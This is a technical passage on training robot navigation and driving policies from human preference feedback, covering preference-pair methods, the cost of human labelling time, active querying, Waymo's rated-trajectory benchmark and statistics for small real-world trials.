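For the evaluation, five professional annotators compared trajectories without knowing which model had produced them, in 199 scenes where the pretrained model had clearly missed the desired style. In 75% of cases, they judged that TrajHF's trajectory matched the style at least as well as the pretrained model's. The figure for ordinary supervised training on the same clips was 65%. Both figures include ties, so they don't show how often the annotators preferred the new trajectory.

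The trajectories also became less varied. On the aggressive clips, the model's average error fell by 25%, but the error of its best trajectory rose by 13%, and a measure of diversity fell from 0.36 to 0.26. Supervised training, by contrast, increased diversity slightly. If nearly all of a car's candidate trajectories overtake a cyclist, it has fewer alternatives when overtaking is unsafe. The annotators judged only whether a trajectory suited the requested style, and nobody rode in the car. The paper also reports a NAVSIM score of 94.0, but this seems to come from the trajectory model before any tuning for style, with the best of 100 candidates selected.

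### Pairs without people

A program can generate any number of preference pairs if it has a formula for scoring the safety of trajectories. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses NAVSIM's score, which combines collisions, staying on the drivable area, progress, time to collision and comfort. After an initial training stage, it samples several trajectories from the policy for each recorded scene. The preferred trajectory is the one with the best combination of safety score and similarity to the human driver's path. The rejected trajectory is one with a low safety score that is otherwise as close as possible to the human path.

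Suppose a driver passes a parked van with little room to spare. A trajectory 30 cm closer would scrape the van, but imitation learning hardly penalises it because it is almost identical to the driver's. Rejecting this trajectory teaches the policy more than rejecting one that leads into a wall, which the policy would probably never choose.

DriveDPO scored 90.0 on NAVSIM, about 2 points above the best comparable methods and below the human drivers' 94.8. The same formula selected the pairs and graded the result, so the score shows that the policy learned the formula. People contributed recorded driving but did not say which trajectories they preferred, and the pairs cannot reflect anything the formula leaves out, such as courtesy. *AeroDPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to drones. It rewinds the simulator and has a program with full information fly a better manoeuvre, which becomes the preferred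 half of the pair.

Pairs of this kind are typical of the field. The survey by Yang and colleagues doesn't count the studies that use human labels, but its descriptions allow a rough estimate. It lists six driving methods under preference alignment, including DriveDPO and TakeAD. Another uses a vision-language model to choose between trajectories. Only *Drive My Way*, which adapts to individual drivers' habits and instructions, clearly depends on particular people's preferences.

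The survey names about 30 systems in its discussion of rewards for reinforcement learning. Most use rules, benchmark scores or other models. Three use people's reactions: one learns from human comparisons, one from physical and physiological feedback, and one from brain signals. The survey also describes a few methods that use takeovers, but the "expert" in such a study may be a program, as in TakeAD. Some projects collect human judgments only for testing, as TrajHF did with its annotators and Waymo does with its rated trajectories.

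## Spending human time well

Teams often replace people with programs to save human time, but papers measure the use of that time in different ways. *Sample efficiency* usually means how little data a method needs to reach a given level of performance. When people do the teaching, collecting that data uses at least four resources: robot steps, labels from people, the minutes they spend watching, and the minutes they spend controlling the robot.

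Asking people for fewer answers can mean the robot needs more steps to learn. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023), people pick which of two states a robot has reached is closer to the goal. Their answers only decide where the robot explores next. The robot learns its policy from its own trips, treating the states it reached as if they had been the goals, so wrong answers slow it down without teaching it the wrong behaviour. In a simulated building with four rooms, asking more often took more answers in total but fewer robot steps.

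A robot arm trained this way learned to pick up and place an object from about 130 labels and five demonstrations, over 20 hours of robot time. In a separate online study, 30 labels took people less than two minutes on average. At that rate, the arm's 130 labels would take less than nine minutes, so the amount of work counted for the experiment depends on whether it includes only the labeling or all 20 hours of robot time.

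### The cost in human minutes

This table converts several studies to minutes. Minutes of attention include any minutes of control.

| Study | Control | Attention | Teacher | What the training built on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning, model car | 1 | About 4 | Person | A map and four hand-chosen measurements |
| PVP4Real, corridor robot | Some of the 7 | 7 | Person | Nothing |
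| ChairNav, wheelchair | 29 | About 300 | Person | A pretrained navigation model |
| FlowPilot, pavement robot | 11 | At least 11 | People | About 18,000 minutes of remote driving, plus other recordings |
| Acrobatic drone | 0 | Up to 283, including computing time | Person | A simulator |
| FAPL, crowd robot | About 290, if each of 500 trips took 35 seconds | About 750 more for comparisons | People | A simulator |
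| Torne and colleagues, simulated kitchen | 0 | Under 180 | 109 people | A simulator |
| PVP4Real, comparison with other takeover methods | 0 | 0 | **Simulated** | 20 million steps to train the teacher |
| APPLE, simulated scores | 0 | 0, but about 21,000 if a person gave two scores a second | **Simulated** | A working planner |

The rows cannot be ranked because the model car had five weights to learn, while FlowPilot had to interpret camera images on city pavements. The studies also defined success differently, and some teachers were researchers who knew the method well. A fair comparison needs the same task, robot and group of people for every method, as in the driving-simulator study that compared PVP with HG-DAgger.

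Small figures for human time are especially misleading when a model has been pretrained. FlowPilot's 11 minutes of takeovers came after about 18,000 minutes of remote driving. However, a company needs to do this pretraining only once. Spread over 1,000 robots, it comes to 18 minutes each, while every robot that needs its own adjustment adds another 11 minutes.

### Choosing the next comparison

A program can save human time by choosing which trajectories to show. One method, *volume removal*, picks the question expected to rule out the most candidate rewards. In practice, it looks for questions whose possible answers are equally likely. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) traces the method to Sadigh and colleagues (2017).

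This has a flaw. If the two trajectories are identical, both answers are equally likely, so volume removal gives the question the highest possible score even though the answer reveals nothing. Bıyık and colleagues therefore recommend *information gain*:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the reward were known

Uncertainty, in bits, is −Σ p × log2(p), where p is the probability of each possible answer. The second term is high when the person would find the question hard.

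Suppose four candidate rewards are equally likely. A question might split them two against two, meaning that two of them favour trajectory A and two favour B, or three against one:

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the reward were known | Information gain | Volume removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two against two, no mistakes | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 0.50 |
| Three against one, no mistakes | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 bits | 0.38 |
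| Identical trajectories | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| Two against two, one answer in five wrong | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 bits | 0.50 |
| Three against one, one answer in 20 wrong | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.56 bits | 0.40 |

If the person makes no mistakes, two well-chosen questions that each split the candidates evenly always identify the reward. Singling out one candidate at a time takes 2.25 questions on average. The last two rows show that an easy question with an uneven split can be worth twice as much as a hard one with an even split. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that has learned that its passenger likes to merge at between 20 and 30 mph. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 mph is better divides the range in half, but no passenger could tell the difference.

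The program chooses one question at a time because the best sequence of questions is too hard to compute. It can also subtract a penalty for asking from each question's information gain, and stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, it would stop once the best remaining question offered less than 0.1 bits of information.

*Ensemble disagreement* is a simpler method. As with the acrobatic drone, the program selects pairs on which several reward models disagree and has a person label them. It doesn't select pairs of identical trajectories, because every model gives both trajectories equal rewards. But the models learn from the same labels, so they can all make the same mistake, and the program then won't select the pairs that would reveal it.

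### Different routes to the same place

These methods can only choose among the trajectories they have. A deterministic navigation policy always takes the same path in the same situation, which leaves nothing to compare. *EnQuery* (2024) solves this by training a group of policies with an extra term that rewards different behavior. For any task, the group produces several paths with the same start, goal and surroundings, so the person can concentrate on style.

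In the experiments, EnQuery gained more information than a widely used method when the number of questions was small. That matters for home robots, whose owners won't answer hundreds of questions. Information gain is an estimate based on a model of how people answer, so it doesn't directly measure how much time EnQuery saves. As de Heuvel explains, EnQuery later supplied the trajectories for the study that compared virtual reality with video.

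### Demonstrations before comparisons

Bıyık and colleagues proved that when a project uses both demonstrations and comparisons, collecting the demonstrations first gives at least as much information as the reverse order. A demonstration gives the same information whenever it is collected, but the program can use earlier demonstrations to choose better comparisons. For example, if the demonstrations show that someone keeps well away from people, the program can skip comparisons that test whether distance matters and use ones that test how long a detour is acceptable.

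The proof assumes that people choose demonstrations according to their reward, with some random error. Real demonstrations can also be biased. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people want an automated car to drive more timidly than they do. Comparisons can correct this bias if the program treats the demonstrations as weak evidence. If it gives them too much weight, it may stop generating questions about caution before the answers reveal the bias.

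### Robots that ask for help

The methods above choose what to ask. A robot can also decide when to ask, so that nobody has to watch it continuously. The usual rule has this form:

ask if unfamiliarity > n, or if risk > r

EnsembleDAgger (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) trains several networks and lets the learner act only when the networks agree and the learner's action is close to the expert's. The second condition requires the expert's action at every step, so the method makes training safer but saves little labelling. ThriftyDAgger (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) avoids this requirement by requesting help only when a state is unfamiliar or the robot seems unlikely to complete its task. It sets the thresholds for both conditions to suit the supervisor's available time. If the supervisor can help in about 1% of states, it would set each threshold near the top 1%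 of recent scores.

A robot's uncertainty only imperfectly predicts when a person would step in. In a driving simulator, *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) found that a fixed uncertainty threshold did not match the expert's takeovers. The threshold also could not adapt as the policy improved. The paper's method instead learns to predict whether a person would take over, given the state and the robot's proposed action. This method needs examples of takeovers to learn from and, like the blocker trained on Atari games, may miss dangers that those examples don't include.

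Even when a robot is uncertain, the answer may not affect what it should do. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, therefore calculate how much better the robot could act if it knew the answer:

value of asking = expected value of the best action after the answer − expected value of the best action now

Suppose a car is stuck behind a slow lorry and its passenger is equally likely to be hurried or relaxed. Overtaking is worth 10 to a hurried passenger and 2 to a relaxed one, while staying behind is worth 4 to a hurried passenger and 8 to a relaxed one. Either action is worth 6 on average. If the car asks and gets a reliable answer, it can choose the action worth 10 or 8, for an average of 9, so asking is worth 3. If both kinds of passenger preferred overtaking, asking would be worth nothing, however unsure the car was about its passenger. The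 car asks only when the value of asking exceeds a threshold.

Twenty-two people tried this method in an online highway simulator. The car asked an average of 8.2 questions with the new method and 10.3 with a rule that had it ask when it was uncertain. With the uncertainty rule, it also repeated the same question on consecutive steps an average of 8.5 times, which never happened with the new method. Among people who cared most about speed, the car's speed differed from their preferred speed by an average of 7.9% with the new method and 14.7% with the uncertainty rule. Most of the benefit therefore came from better questions, since the number of questions fell by only a fifth.

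The simulator also allowed people to answer immediately. A pavement robot can stop and wait for an answer, but a car cannot stop on a motorway, and its passenger may need time to respond. Myers and colleagues suggest predicting questions several steps ahead to give people more time.

### Learned intervention and self-aware driving

*UniIntervene++* reduces how much a person has to control the robot by adding automated helpers. One steers a robot arm back to a demonstrated path, and another runs a program written for the task. A scheduler learns when to use each helper and when to let the robot's own policy control the arm. It also regularly runs the policy alone to measure how much the policy has improved.

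Across five tasks, people controlled the arm for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54% for a method that relied on an operator's corrections. The average success rate was 90%, against 84% for that method. But the helpers or a person still controlled 56% of the steps, and the arm failed completely on both tasks that the researchers tested without the task program. Much of the human effort had therefore moved from the operator to the programmer.

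People also save less time on watching the robot than on controlling it. The longest task took 131 minutes of training, with a person in control for about 24 seconds. If someone had to stand by throughout, the training still took 131 minutes of their attention.

For driving, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, use a threshold that moves. A group of networks predicts what will happen over the next few steps, and the program combines two of their outputs:

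risk score = β × predicted chance of a safety violation + (1 − β) × uncertainty of the prediction

An expert takes over when the score passes a threshold, which falls when recent predictions have been inaccurate. Suppose the threshold ranges from 0.7 in familiar surroundings to 0.3 in very unfamiliar ones, and β is 0.5. A predicted risk of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.7 give a score of 0.55. The car would keep driving on a familiar road, where the threshold is 0.7, but hand over control on a road unfamiliar enough to lower the threshold to 0.5.

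In simulated traffic designed to cause collisions, the trained car crashed in 13% of test scenes, compared with 44% for standard reinforcement learning. On a real wheeled robot, the method succeeded in all 80 trials and HG-DAgger in 70. These results show better driving, but they don't measure human time saved. The experts in all three simulated tests were trained policies, one of which had learned from human demonstrations and corrections that also took someone's time.

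### Confident and wrong

A robot that decides when to ask for help can miss the situations where it most needs it. If its cameras make a glass door look like an open corridor, several networks trained on the same images may all predict that the way is clear. The robot then won't ask for help or be corrected, and training it on the answers to its other questions won't fix the mistake. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that damaged sensors or very unusual scenes can make their risk score inaccurate and delay a takeover.

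Suppose a delivery robot meets 100 dangerous situations a month and asks for help in 95 of them. The supervisor sees 95 sensible requests and has good reason to trust the robot, but nobody is watching during the other five. A team can look for these missed cases by reviewing randomly chosen recordings from times when the robot did not ask for help. The robot also needs a safety filter that doesn't rely on the camera it uses to decide when to ask.

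### Labels from a vision-language model

Preferences can also come from a model instead of people. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that handles images and text, to choose among 12 trajectories that a Waymo driving model proposed for each scene. Given camera images, overhead drawings of the trajectories, the car's speed and its route, Gemini described the scene and its risks, then picked one trajectory. Pairing this choice with each of the other 11 gave 11 comparisons for direct preference optimisation.

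The study compares the trajectories Gemini chose with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. Gemini's choices scored 7.30 on average, barely above the 7.23 for the trajectories the driving model gave the highest probability, but they were 8% closer to the trajectories people rated highest. The study doesn't report how often Gemini and people chose the same trajectory.

The labels were more useful in training than this small difference suggests:

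| Training after pretraining | Human rating score | Average distance from the top-rated trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Gemini's comparisons only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Copying the top-rated human trajectory | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Copying, then human comparisons | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Copying, then Gemini's comparisons | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Human data produced most of the improvement in the rating score. Training the model to copy it raised the score by 0.55, and adding Gemini's comparisons raised it by another 0.32. Gemini's comparisons led to a higher rating score than human comparisons did, but also a larger distance error. Each scene had up to 11 comparisons from Gemini and three from people, so the result doesn't show that a single comparison from Gemini is as good as a person's. The driving model had also learned from a large internal dataset before this training.

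### Labels from written rules

*SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) generated 2,000 comparisons for a robot that navigates crowds, using three written criteria. A clip without a collision beats one with a collision. If the clips tie on collisions, the one with more progress towards the goal wins. Time spent dangerously close to people only adjusts how strong the preference is.

The rule has the same kind of flaw as a badly weighted reward. If neither clip contains a collision, the one with more progress gets a preference of at least 0.6 out of 1. A robot that gains an extra centimetre by staying dangerously close to someone therefore beats one that keeps its distance.

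The researchers trained policies on the same recordings with three algorithms, then tested each in 500 simulated trips:

| Source of the reward | Success, algorithm 1 (IQL) | Success, algorithm 2 (CQL) | Success, algorithm 3 (TD3BC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written formula | 93.4% | 36.4% | 82.4% |
| Human comparisons | 93.2% | 82.6% | 62.2% |
| SPLC's automatic comparisons | 94.6% | 95.4% | 90.6% |

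The differences in the first column are small enough to be due to chance, but the others are large. Turning rules into comparisons can evidently give some algorithms a better training signal than a hand-written formula. However, Chen and colleagues measured success, collisions, timeouts and travel time, which are largely the same criteria used to make the labels. They did not measure whether people agreed with the labels or found the robot more courteous.

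### When the hand-designed reward returns

If a program can calculate every preference label from logged positions and speeds, the engineer has already written a reward. SPLC does this openly. The method can still help, because ranking criteria may be easier than choosing weights, and a learned reward can give feedback at every step. But as with DriveDPO, the labels cannot reflect a social norm that the engineer left out of the criteria.

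*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a less obvious case. A language model compares two simulated robot trajectories using their numerical data, and a vision-language model compares them using selected images. Each does this several times with the order changed, and hand-written rules combine their answers according to confidence. If both have low confidence, the program gives no preference. The labels were more accurate than those from the vision-language model alone, but accuracy was measured as agreement with the benchmark's expert-written reward, so perfect labels would only reproduce that reward's preferences. The tests covered walking, standing upright and arm movements, so they are also little evidence of how well the method would judge courtesy on a pavement.

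Gemini's labels, by contrast, don't come from a formula and may reflect norms that the engineers never listed, but they still depend on the model's training and on its instructions about what to consider. A team can check whether such labels match its users' wishes by having people judge a random sample of the same pairs. At 16 seconds per comparison, the rate in the acrobatic drone study, 100 pairs would take about 27 minutes. If people and the model agreed on 80 of them, the true rate of agreement would probably be between 71% and 87%. A second person should also judge the same pairs, because two people may agree with each other no more often than people agree with the model.

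## Testing whether the robot learned what people wanted

A team that trains a robot on a written reward can report how much of that reward the robot earns, but a team has no such number if it turned to human feedback because nobody could write the formula. Most teams report a substitute, which can improve without the robot behaving any more as people want. The acrobatic drone study, for example, measured success by a written reward that its own annotator contradicted in about four pairs out of ten.

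### What teams report instead

The easiest substitute is to measure the average distance between the policy's planned path and a recorded human path. This measure counts any departure from the recorded path as error, even if the other path is just as good. If the recording shows a delivery robot passing to the left of a bench, a policy that passes acceptably on the right may be 2 m from the recorded path, while one that clips the bench may be 30 cm away. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight driving methods and found no significant relation between distance error and how well the methods drove in a simulator (a correlation of −0.36). The NAVSIM score, which includes collisions and progress, had a correlation of 0.90 with driving performance in simulation, but still ranked some methods in the wrong order.

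Success rates depend on what counts as success. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe three researchers who watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called it a failure and one called it a success. Evaluators could also disagree about whether a robot succeeded if it reached its address after waiting four minutes behind a bin.

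A robot's collision rate depends on who is nearby. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) reports that several robots hit visitors after operating safely around their developers. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the robots' way.

The takeover rate depends on the supervisor's caution as well as the robot's driving. Suppose a delivery robot has 20 awkward moments in 10 km, two of which would end in a collision. A cautious supervisor takes over in 12 of them and a relaxed one in 4. If the cautious supervisor tests the old policy and the relaxed one tests the new policy, takeovers fall by two thirds even if the policies are identical. FlowPilot's field results have this weakness because its operators decided when to step in. A team can reduce the problem by having the same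 supervisors test both versions without knowing which is running. It can also use recordings to count takeovers that prevented a collision separately from those that reflected the supervisor's preferences.

Ratings come closest to measuring what people want, and Francis and colleagues call reports from people who experience the robot directly the gold standard. But familiarity makes people more lenient. Researchers told Francis and colleagues that newcomers accepted fewer errors than robotics researchers, who accepted fewer than the staff who handled the robots every day. People also adapt after a single encounter, so a policy may get better ratings simply because participants saw it second. Ratings also depend on who gives them, since a wheelchair user in a hurry and the pedestrian they pass may judge the same manoeuvre differently.

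The learned reward is the least informative substitute for human evaluation when the robot has trained to maximise it, because a high score may mean only that the policy has found a way to score well without doing what people wanted. Testing the reward model on comparisons left out of its training helps, but only if they include the trained policy's behaviour. A separate model can also evaluate the robot. *DriveReward* (2026) trains one to evaluate driving trajectories, and it was more accurate than general-purpose models on the paper's own benchmark. Francis and colleagues recommend learned measures for improving a policy before people test it, but found none that suited every application.

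### Waymo's rated trajectories

Waymo's WOD-E2E benchmark replaces the single recorded path with three trajectories that people have rated. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long, which show rare events such as a flock of birds on the road or a person falling off a scooter. An automated search of one set of logs covering 6.39 million miles picked out 6,888 miles, and reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the driving.

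The benchmark uses 2,037 segments for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. The ratings come from a three-step process:

1. A labeller picks the moment when the event becomes visible and the car has to make a decision.
2. A program generates up to 64 possible trajectories for the next five seconds and narrows them to about a dozen. The labeller chooses three that differ, including at least one good one.
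3. The labeller gives each trajectory 10 points, then deducts 2 for each violation involving safety, the law or slow reactions, and 1 for each case of unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more when a trajectory has several faults.

The Rater Feedback Score then grades a policy's plan by its distance from these trajectories three and five seconds ahead. Each trajectory has a *trust region* around it, a rectangle within which a plan gets the trajectory's full rating. At 11 m/s or more, the region extends 1 m to each side and 4 m ahead and behind after three seconds, and 1.8 m and 7.2 m after five. These distances shrink at lower speeds, down to half below 1.4 m/s. Outside the region, the score falls quickly:

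score = rating × 0.1^(r − 1)

Here r is the plan's distance from the trajectory divided by the size of the region. This is calculated both lengthways and sideways, and r is the larger result. A plan at twice the permitted distance gets a tenth of the rating, or 4 if that tenth is below 4.

### One score by hand

Suppose a scooter is lying in the road and the car is travelling at 6.2 m/s, which shrinks the trust regions to 75% of their full size. The labeller gives 10 to swerving left (A), 7 to stopping (B) and 4 to driving almost straight on (C). The policy plans to swerve left, but not as far as A:

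| | After 3 seconds | After 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted distance lengthways | 3.0 m | 5.4 m |
| Permitted distance sideways | 0.75 m | 1.35 m |
| Plan's distance from A lengthways | 1.5 m | 2.7 m |
| Plan's distance from A sideways | 0.60 m | 1.62 m |
| r | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Score from A | 10 | 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3 |

If B and C give lower scores at both times, the plan gets the average of 10 and 6.3, or about 8.2.

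This calculation follows Xu and colleagues, who take the highest score from any of the three trajectories. The challenge rules in Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* use the closest trajectory instead. Under that rule, if the plan is inside C's region after five seconds and closer to C than to A, it gets 4 at that point and 7 overall. A team that calculates the score itself should therefore say which rule it used.

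The regions are long because depth is hard to judge from camera images. With full-size regions, a plan can be 7.2 m further down the road than the best trajectory after five seconds and still get full marks, even if a pedestrian is standing in those 7.2 m.

### Does the score predict good driving?

The supplement to *WOD-E2E* uses Waymax, a driving simulator, to compare the Rater Feedback Score with distance error. The researchers made the simulated car follow the rated trajectories while other road users reacted to it, and measured its progress and whether it collided, left the road or drove the wrong way. The trajectory with the best Rater Feedback Score was also the best by these measurements 82% of the time, compared with 51% for distance error.

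This is good evidence that the raters' judgments agree with what happens in simulation, but weaker evidence for the scoring formula. A rated trajectory lies at the centre of its own trust region, so its score is largely the rater's number, and the test provides little evidence of how well the formula grades new plans that fall between rated trajectories. The car also followed a fixed path, so the experiment did not test whether a policy could respond or recover.

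WOD-E2E is an *open-loop* test, meaning it scores a plan against a recording without letting the policy drive. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and attribute it to the resources needed to simulate realistic camera images. Each test starts from a position that the recorded car reached, so a policy that would have approached the scooter too fast starts at a sensible speed instead. The policy also receives the car's movements over the previous four seconds. Labellers were told to choose a moment when the car had already begun to respond, so those movements may reveal part of the answer. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting results from both recorded scenes and a simulator in which other traffic reacts.

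The ratings also depend on the instructions. Under the standard deductions, a trajectory with a near miss loses 2 points, the same as one that brakes unnecessarily and then hesitates. A company that deducted 5 points for a near miss could rank the same policies differently. The instructions have no category for courtesy, so a policy that passes cyclists legally but uncomfortably close may lose no points.

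The top scores are now close together. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) came first in Waymo's 2025 challenge with 7.99, and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reached 8.135 on the same test set. The recorded driving, which includes some by autonomous cars, scored 8.13 on the validation set. The test set seems harder, because Poutine's base model scored 8.12 in validation but 7.91 in testing. The newer model would therefore probably score higher than the recorded driving on the test set.

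Poutine used the Rater Feedback Score as its training reward on the 479 validation scenes, which raised its test score from 7.91 to 7.99. The higher score doesn't by itself make it a better driver. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* also trained on the validation set and describes its test results as more informative for that reason. Results on the hidden test scenes show that what these models learned carries over to new events, but they can't reveal a flaw in the formula the models trained on.

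### What 20 trials can show

Tests on real robots are usually small. PVP4Real's delivery robot, for example, avoided a stationary obstacle in 17 of 20 trials. The success rate is 85%, but a robot with a somewhat different true rate could easily produce the same result. The *Wilson interval* gives a plausible range:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.85 and n = 20, the range is 0.64 to 0.95, so the robot might fail anywhere from about one time in 20 to about one time in three. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives an upper limit above 1. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval or an exact method when success rates are close to 0 or 1.

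Comparing two policies takes far more trials. According to *Physical AI*, a team needs about 356 trials of each policy to reliably tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one. A *sequential test* can reduce that number by letting the team check results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to graded measures, which carry more information than success or failure. Repeatedly checking an ordinary 95% interval and stopping as soon as it looks favourable too often makes a policy seem better when it isn't.

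Simulation can replace some real trials if its results match reality. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) estimates real performance from a few real runs and many simulated ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a method of this kind that reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when simulated and real results are closely correlated, but doesn't reduce it when they are unrelated.

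All these calculations assume independent trials. If a robot makes ten deliveries in one run and a wheel slips out of alignment after the second, the misalignment can affect all eight remaining results. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for factory robots, therefore recommends counting runs instead of the jobs within them, or accounting for the dependence another way. Similarly, support for a claim that a robot can handle new pavements depends on how many pavements the team tested, and 100 trips along one street count as only one pavement.

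Rare failures require long distances. If a robot fails on average once every N km, at random, the probability of driving D km without a failure is:

P(no failure) = exp(−D/N)

To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in N km, a robot must drive about 3N km without one. For one failure in 1,000 km, that means about 3,000 km, or 75 days at 40 km a day. If the robot fails once, the required distance rises to about 4,700 km. The policy must stay the same throughout, and the routes must resemble those the robot will drive later. Even with no failures, FlowPilot's 2.8 km of test routes could have shown only that failures were rarer than one in 0.9 km.

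### A test protocol

The following protocol for a delivery robot combines published guidelines with the checks above:

1. **Define success before the first run.** Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write the criteria and someone else apply them, which exposes ambiguous wording. For a delivery robot, the criteria should include a time limit and a minimum distance from people.
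2. **Use new places.** Choose about 20 pavements that do not appear in the training data. Include common encounters from Francis and colleagues' list, such as meeting someone head-on, at a blind corner or in a narrow doorway.
3. **Recruit new people.** They should not have met the robot before, and each should see the policies in a random order. Ask direct questions such as "How safe was the robot's motion?", and keep the questionnaire short because tired people give less reliable answers.
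4. **Keep the trainers out of the evaluation.** Alternate the policies within each session without telling the evaluators which is running. In *EndoRSI* (2026), a study of medical robots, reviewers judged shuffled videos with no information about the policy.
5. **Count the safety filter's activations.** A robot that never hits anyone because its filter brakes 30 times per kilometre has not learned to avoid people. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting what triggers the filter, how often it acts and how it affects progress. These counts should come from the robot's log, since a video may not show them. *EndoRSI* took its emergency stops from the live record for this reason.
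6. **Compare the policy with a tuned written reward.** Give an engineer as many hours to adjust the reward as people spent giving feedback, and train both policies in the same simulator. Francis and colleagues also suggest a planner that drives straight ahead and stops at obstacles as a minimum standard, and a human operator as an upper one.
7. **Retest after every update.** Repeat a fixed set of encounters that includes every past failure, and run the old policy again as well. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a policy that folded shirts with two robot arms. It had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, but it failed all eight trials after someone reorganised the lab. Without the repeat, a team could have blamed a new policy for a change in the room.

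For each policy, the team should report the spread of results as well as the average, because two robots can both keep an average of 1.2 m from people even if one of them occasionally passes within 10 cm.

Testing the learned policy, the written-reward policy and the simple planner on 20 pavements takes 60 runs. At ten minutes each, the runs take ten hours, so a team can do them after a major update but not after every night's training. It can first run the fixed encounters in simulation and reject any version that does worse than the previous one. The versions that pass still need a test with people before the robot returns to the pavement, because simulation cannot show whether people feel comfortable around it.
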